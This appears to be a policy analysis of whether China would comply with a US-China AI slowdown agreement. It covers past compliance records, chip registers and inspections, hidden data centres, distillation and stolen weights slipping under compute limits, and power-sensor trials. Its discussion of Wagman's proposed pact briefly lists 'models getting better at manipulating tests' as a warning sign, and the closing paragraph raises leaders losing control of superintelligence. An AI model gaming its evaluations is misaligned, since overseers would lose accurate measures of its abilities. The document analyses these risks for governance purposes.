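China could have made its denial easier to believe. The 2020 edition accused China of blocking monitors' access to data from seismic sensors on its territory, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. American officials say China has also refused to allow monitoring stations as close to its test site as the United States allows to its own in Nevada. The test-ban treaty would allow inspections that could settle such disputes, but it has not entered into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

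### Agreements that America has left

Chinese officials who doubt that the United States would keep an AI agreement can also point to precedents. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, the treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies agreement on surveillance flights in 2020. It has also left the Paris climate agreement twice.

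The Iran deal probably matters most to Beijing, because China was a party to it. When Trump withdrew, international inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's nuclear limits. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that even good verification won't hold the United States to a deal that a new president dislikes.

Leaving an agreement is usually legal and more honest than cheating in secret, but the effect on the other party can be similar. If China slowed its AI companies for two years and America then withdrew, China would not recover the development time it had lost.

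American officials have not tried hard to calm this fear. DiNanno (2026) told the Senate in March that he had promised to reconsider "any agreement that constrains the United States or our interests", which would include a slowdown agreement. In 2020 a WTO panel also ruled that some of Trump's first tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. China has never been able to enforce that ruling, because the United States appealed to a court that had no judges after Washington had blocked their appointment.

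### What went with compliance

The table compares the cases. The gains from cheating are rough judgements.

| Agreement | What China promised | How others could check | Gain from breaking it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking pledge, 2015 | Not to steal business secrets online to help companies | Security companies, spies and regular talks | Large | Hacking fell, but the US says it returned by 2018 |
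| Phase One purchases, 2020 | To buy $502.4 billion of American exports in two years | Public trade statistics | Modest | China bought 57% |
| Phase One intellectual property | Stronger laws and better enforcement | Published laws, complaints from companies | Modest to large | China passed the laws; the US disputes the enforcement |
| WTO, since 2001 | Open markets and respect for rulings | Complaints and judges | Often large until a ruling | China usually changed the measure but kept some informal practices |
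| Montreal Protocol | No CFC-11 production after 2010 | Air samples from outside China | Small for the state, about $150 a tonne for companies | About five years of illegal production, then a return to earlier emissions |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | No nuclear explosions | Distant seismic stations, no inspections | Possibly large | The US alleges a test in 2020; monitors can't confirm it |

China corrected its behaviour most clearly when outsiders could measure the breach without its help, as they could when wind carried CFC-11 from China to South Korea. In the hacking and nuclear cases, the accusers relied on intelligence they would not publish in full, and China denied the accusations.

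But good measurement wasn't enough. China didn't buy the American goods it had promised to buy, even though the shortfall was public. It lost little by falling short, whereas it valued its WTO membership and its standing under the Montreal Protocol. Money from the ozone fund probably also helped it comply with the Protocol.

Who benefited from cheating also mattered. Small foam companies gained from CFC-11, while the Chinese state got mostly embarrassment, so cracking down was an easy choice. But the state could gain a great deal from stolen aircraft designs or better warheads. A slowdown agreement would be more like the aircraft and warhead cases, because the central government wants advanced AI for itself. In one respect, though, it would be easier to enforce than the CFC-11 ban, because China has only a handful of leading AI developers. That makes them much more like the 50 licensed chemical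 producers it inspected often than the foam makers it lost track of.

Six cases can't support a precise forecast. Suppose someone leaves out the intellectual-property chapter as too disputed, counts the WTO and the Montreal Protocol as promises that China broadly kept, and counts the other three as broken. That is two out of five. A standard formula for estimating a probability from a few cases, starting from no opinion at all, adds one to the successes and two to the total:

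(2 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 43%

The true figure has a 90% chance of lying between about 15% and 73%. The estimate depends mostly on how we classify two cases. If we decided that the alleged nuclear test never happened, it would rise to 57%. If we instead counted the five years of illegal CFC-11 production as a broken promise, it would fall to 29%.

These cases are a poor guide to how often China keeps its promises, because they became well known when somebody accused China of breaking its word or took it to court. Yang writes that China has joined international agreements in almost every area of environmental policy and has generally kept them. Few people outside those fields have heard of most of these agreements. But few of them asked China to give up anything as valuable as advanced AI.

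## Could cheating be detected when capabilities can be copied?

Inspectors could probably detect a country that secretly trained a frontier model from scratch, though perhaps not quickly. They would have much less chance of detecting a country that fine-tuned an existing model on the answers of a rival's model, which can take about 1/2,000 as much computing. A country that stole a model's weights would not need to do any training. An agreement that limits only training compute could therefore hold back the best models without stopping the country that is behind from catching up.

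### What inspectors would check

One of the most detailed draft treaties comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers fear that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Further training of existing models could not exceed 10²³ operations. The ban is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Two other proposals allow up to 10²⁷, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

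This would be close to a halt, which is more than the pacing Amodei asks for. But in *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, argues that slowing AI would need largely the same inspections as stopping it.

The checks start with counting chips. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a declared facility. Each government would submit a register of locations and serial numbers within 120 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of them. China's chip factories would also have to admit inspectors or stop making AI chips.

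Before a training run above 10²² operations, the developer would show inspectors its code, its data and an estimate of the computing required. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could later rerun declared work to check that the records were accurate. Rivals have usually inspected each other directly. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that the parties themselves carried out 58 of the 61 kinds of check in the two-party agreements it studied.

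*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible checks into six layers. Any one layer, if fully developed, could provide evidence of compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Keep a record of what each chip runs | Both sides must trust the chip's makers |
| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
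| Sensors | Measure power use and check that the declared computing adds up | Analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Give staff a safe way to report violations, and a reason to | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

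Governments could start using the last three soon. Baker and colleagues thought cheats could probably get around the first three until engineers had done much more work on them. They considered only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which leaves out a lot of copying.

### How large could a secret site be?

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones, though the test included only four of those. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look much like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

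At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a thousand hidden chips could reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. A small secret site could therefore break the MIRI treaty easily, but would struggle to break one with a much higher limit.

Large sites are harder to hide, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a government that tried hard could hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Ten thousand chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming a company, and 1% of those would fill an 11,000-chip site. Most of these chips are presumably in ordinary data centres, but inspectors would have to find nearly all of them to be confident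 that none were at a hidden site.

### Copying needs far less computing

A standard rule estimates the computing in a training run as six operations for each parameter and each token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek's experiment with R1, in which a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters learned from about 800,000 samples, is a convenient example. Suppose each sample had 5,000 tokens and the student went through them all twice. That makes 8 billion tokens:

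6 × 32 billion × 8 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹

If the base model's original training used 18 trillion tokens, it took:

6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴

Training the base model would break the MIRI treaty, because it took about three and a half times the compute limit. The fine-tuning took only 0.04% as much compute as the original training. That is less than a sixth of the amount that requires approval, so the developer wouldn't have to report it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and warns that distillation can keep a capable model below a compute threshold.

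The table shows how long each step would take at secret sites of different sizes, assuming the chips run at half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic.

| H100 chips | Fine-tuning on the copied answers | Training the base model | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 27 hours | 7 years | The owner needn't declare it |
| 100 | 4 hours | 13 months | Very unlikely from its appearance |
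| 1,000 | 26 minutes | 40 days | Difficult |
| 10,000 | 3 minutes | 4 days | Usually, unless someone conceals it |

A bigger student model would not necessarily change this. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only that fraction. A model with a trillion parameters that used 32 billion for each token would need the same 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. The computation the teacher uses to write the answers wouldn't count towards the limit either, because the draft limits training and the teacher is only being run.

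Lowering the limit would not help much. To catch this example, inspectors would have to monitor work that eight H100s can finish in a little over two days, including a lot of research at universities and small companies.

Whistleblowers would also be less useful for detecting copying, because fewer people need to know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that somebody reports it is then 87% if 200 people know, but 10% if ten people know.

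Inspectors might still detect a serious attempt to match a frontier model. The developer would probably follow the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which uses far more computing. If that took the project past 10²² operations, the developer would have to show inspectors its training data, and they might recognise Claude's answers in it.

If everyone obeyed the limit on large training runs, China could use distillation to catch up with the best existing American models, but not to go far beyond them. Catching up would end America's lead, but it wouldn't defeat MIRI's main aim of preventing superintelligence. The danger would be greater if one developer broke the limit, because other companies could then distill its model without breaking the limit themselves.

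Better training methods would also weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in just over four years. At the fastest rate Barnett cites, sixtyfold a year, that drop would take little more than a year. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training, but inspectors would find ideas harder to track than chips.

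### Stolen weights are harder still

Someone who steals a model's weights can skip training, so inspectors have no training run to find. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep an undeclared cluster of up to sixteen H100s, which have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a stolen model of that size.

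Sixteen chips could serve a team of hackers or researchers, but not millions of customers. A government would need 16,000 chips to run a thousand copies of the model, and satellites could probably find them if they were all in one place. The government could instead try to use declared data centres, which the treaty allows to run existing models. Inspectors there would have to work out what the model was doing, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

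Returning the stolen model wouldn't solve the problem. Inspectors can watch a country cut up a missile, but they can't confirm that it has deleted every copy of a file. Even ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips and in storage. An agreement would therefore have to rely mostly on preventing theft.

### How much would inspectors learn?

Under the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors would see the training code and data of American companies, and American inspectors would see the same from Chinese companies. Developers would also have to give copies of their models to the treaty's technical body if it asked. American companies that accuse China of stealing their know-how would find this very hard to accept.

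The draft agreement tries to protect secrets by supervising inspectors, logging what they look at and forbidding them to take data away. But some valuable research ideas are short enough for inspectors to memorise. Beijing would also worry about the register, which would tell the United States where China's AI data centres are. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that gathering the chips in known places makes them easier to disable. For military sites, the draft allows more automatic checks and less access for foreigners.

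The superpowers faced a similar conflict over nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) reports that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Later that year they agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were hard to detect. The United States and China could likewise limit large training runs and exempt small ones that they can't check.

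One way to protect secrets is to replace the human inspector with a computer program. Lawfare points out that both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it records only what the check requires, which they can't do with a person. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown how organisations can inspect a program together and then run it on data they keep private from each other.

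The two sides would still need a computer they both trust. *If you can't trust then verify* argues that neither would trust chips the other had designed, because a spy agency might have tampered with them. It describes the Glass Perimeter, a proposal to copy the signals carrying data with optical splitters so that each side could, in principle, analyse its copy on its own chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking, but so far the design is only an outline.

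Better security could make these checks harder. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where participants found that the strictest security level for weights may require encrypting traffic inside the data centre, which could conflict with monitoring it. They discussed ways around this, but until engineers solve the problem, the parties to an agreement might have to choose between the strongest protection for their weights and letting the other side see what their chips are doing.

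### How ready are the tools?

Sensors outside the chip are attractive because they measure electricity without access to the model or its data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reported a test on a single Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson clamped a probe to the chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The monitoring software compared the current with recordings of the chip idling and answering prompts, and raised an alarm when it looked different. The software needed no examples of training. It detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary work, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

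This is a good result for such a cheap check, but a data centre would be much harder to monitor. If each of 100,000 chips produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. That figure is uncertain because the test produced only one false alarm, and inspectors could reduce the number by combining sensors or looking only at alarms that persist. The test also used a model with only 168 million parameters, and nobody adjusted the hidden training to fool the detector. Kimpson found that the check can fail without warning if the operator trains a model while inspectors are recording what normal work looks like.

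Two other tests from 2026 used software that had learned from examples to recognise AI training. Kimpson reports that in both tests the software detected training 97 to 98% of the time under ordinary conditions. When the operator disguised the training in ways the software hadn't encountered, detection fell as low as 43% in one test and 48% in the other, though an additional check raised the second figure to at least 98%.

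Kimpson's sensor detected fine-tuning as well as other training. It could therefore help against copying in declared data centres if an agreement required companies to report all fine-tuning there, however small. It couldn't show whose answers a model was learning from, and it would be no use on undeclared chips.

Larger trials have begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that uses network taps on a rack of H200 chips and recomputes the work to check it. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds these tools, so it would benefit from demand for them. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

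The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded in 2025 that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They have not made one yet. IFP recommends that the United States help build a fully verifiable data centre and use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A joint demonstration would be particularly valuable, because a system that only Americans had tested would do little to reassure Beijing.

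### Clauses on copying

An agreement could also deal with copying directly, through rules on security, access and evasion.

A security clause would require each country's leading developers to protect their weights to an agreed standard, perhaps one of RAND's levels, and to allow independent tests. This would protect America's lead. China would gain less at first because it publishes the weights of most of its best models, but *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle for AI Model Supremacy* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Beijing is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. Both countries would gain from keeping dangerous models away from criminals. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* says companies could already build very secure sites for running models if they accepted fixed software and limited connections.

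China might resist if the security clause restricted open-weight models. According to the Trivium China Podcast, about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, build on Chinese ones. That gives China influence it would be reluctant to lose. China would lose less of that influence if the clause covered only models above an agreed level of ability. A promise not to steal the other side's weights would be worth adding, but it would be as hard to check as the 2015 promise on hacking.

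An access clause would require companies to check who their customers are, and governments to shut down services that resell access under false names. American officials could easily test part of this by trying to buy a Claude account on Taobao. MacCarthy says Chinese authorities implicitly tolerate foreign proxy services, but recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's models for fear of American surveillance. So Beijing may want some of these checks for its own reasons.

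In return, Washington could encourage American companies to sell access to identified Chinese customers. This would address part of China's complaint about geographic restrictions. Those customers could still distil the models, but the companies would know which customers to cut off.

The third clause would require both countries to ban their companies from using false identities or getting around blocks to obtain answers from a foreign model. It wouldn't ban distillation itself, which Beijing defends. Because the clause would also bind American companies, China could sign it without admitting that its own had done anything wrong. America would gain a way to have offenders punished in China, where American courts have little power. China would gain the same protection for its closed models, and perhaps a promise that Washington would not impose sanctions on companies that complied.

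Investigators would still have to prove who was behind an account. An independent auditor could examine the logs without Anthropic having to give them to the Chinese government.

China would probably give up more than America under these clauses, because its companies allegedly do most of the covert copying and may gain about half a year from it. China would want something in exchange, such as chips or access to models. America would also have to accept that, if the clauses worked, its own slowdown would be less likely to slow China.

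### Is verification impossible?

David Sacks's remark that "we can't verify" is too strong for large training runs, but close to right for small-scale copying. The superpowers had little trust in each other during the Cold War, yet Barnett points out that they accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites. Sacks has a better case if he means only that we can't verify today, since nobody has shown that the new tools work in a full-sized data centre where a government is trying to hide something.

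Wagman also thinks perfect verification is impossible, but argues that a pact doesn't need it. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Under Wagman's proposal, the two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself, models getting better at manipulating tests, or a sudden rise in chip use. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than the safeguards against it, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development.

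Unlike limits on compute, warning signs based on what a model can do apply equally to a model that someone distilled or stole. But evaluators would need to be able to test the model. Outsiders might notice a sudden rise in chip use, but only people inside a company can tell how much of its research is done by AI. Wagman's pact would therefore need inspectors inside companies as well, and would run into the same conflict over secrets.

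Wagman's test is whether cheating is likely enough to be detected, and costly enough, that complying makes more sense. If p is the chance of getting caught, cheating is worthwhile only when:

(1 − p) × gain if undetected > p × loss if caught

Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation. If the three were independent, at least one would succeed 66% of the time, and cheating would be worthwhile only if the gain from getting away with it were about twice the loss from being caught. With all six layers at 30%, the chance of detection would rise to 88%, and the gain would have to be more than seven times the loss. These numbers are invented and probably too optimistic, because a government that organised the cheating could coach its staff and falsify its records at the same time.

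China could lose a lot from being caught cheating if America responded by resuming development at full speed and cutting off more chips. It would lose less if the cheating were detected late. Foam makers illegally used CFC-11 for about five years before scientists reported it, and a secret AI project might need only months.

Whether China cheated would depend as much on what it thought it could gain as on its chance of getting caught. Even an 88% chance of getting caught might not deter Chinese or American leaders who believed that the first country with superintelligence would dominate the world. Leaders who thought they would probably lose control of it would have far less reason to build it in secret.
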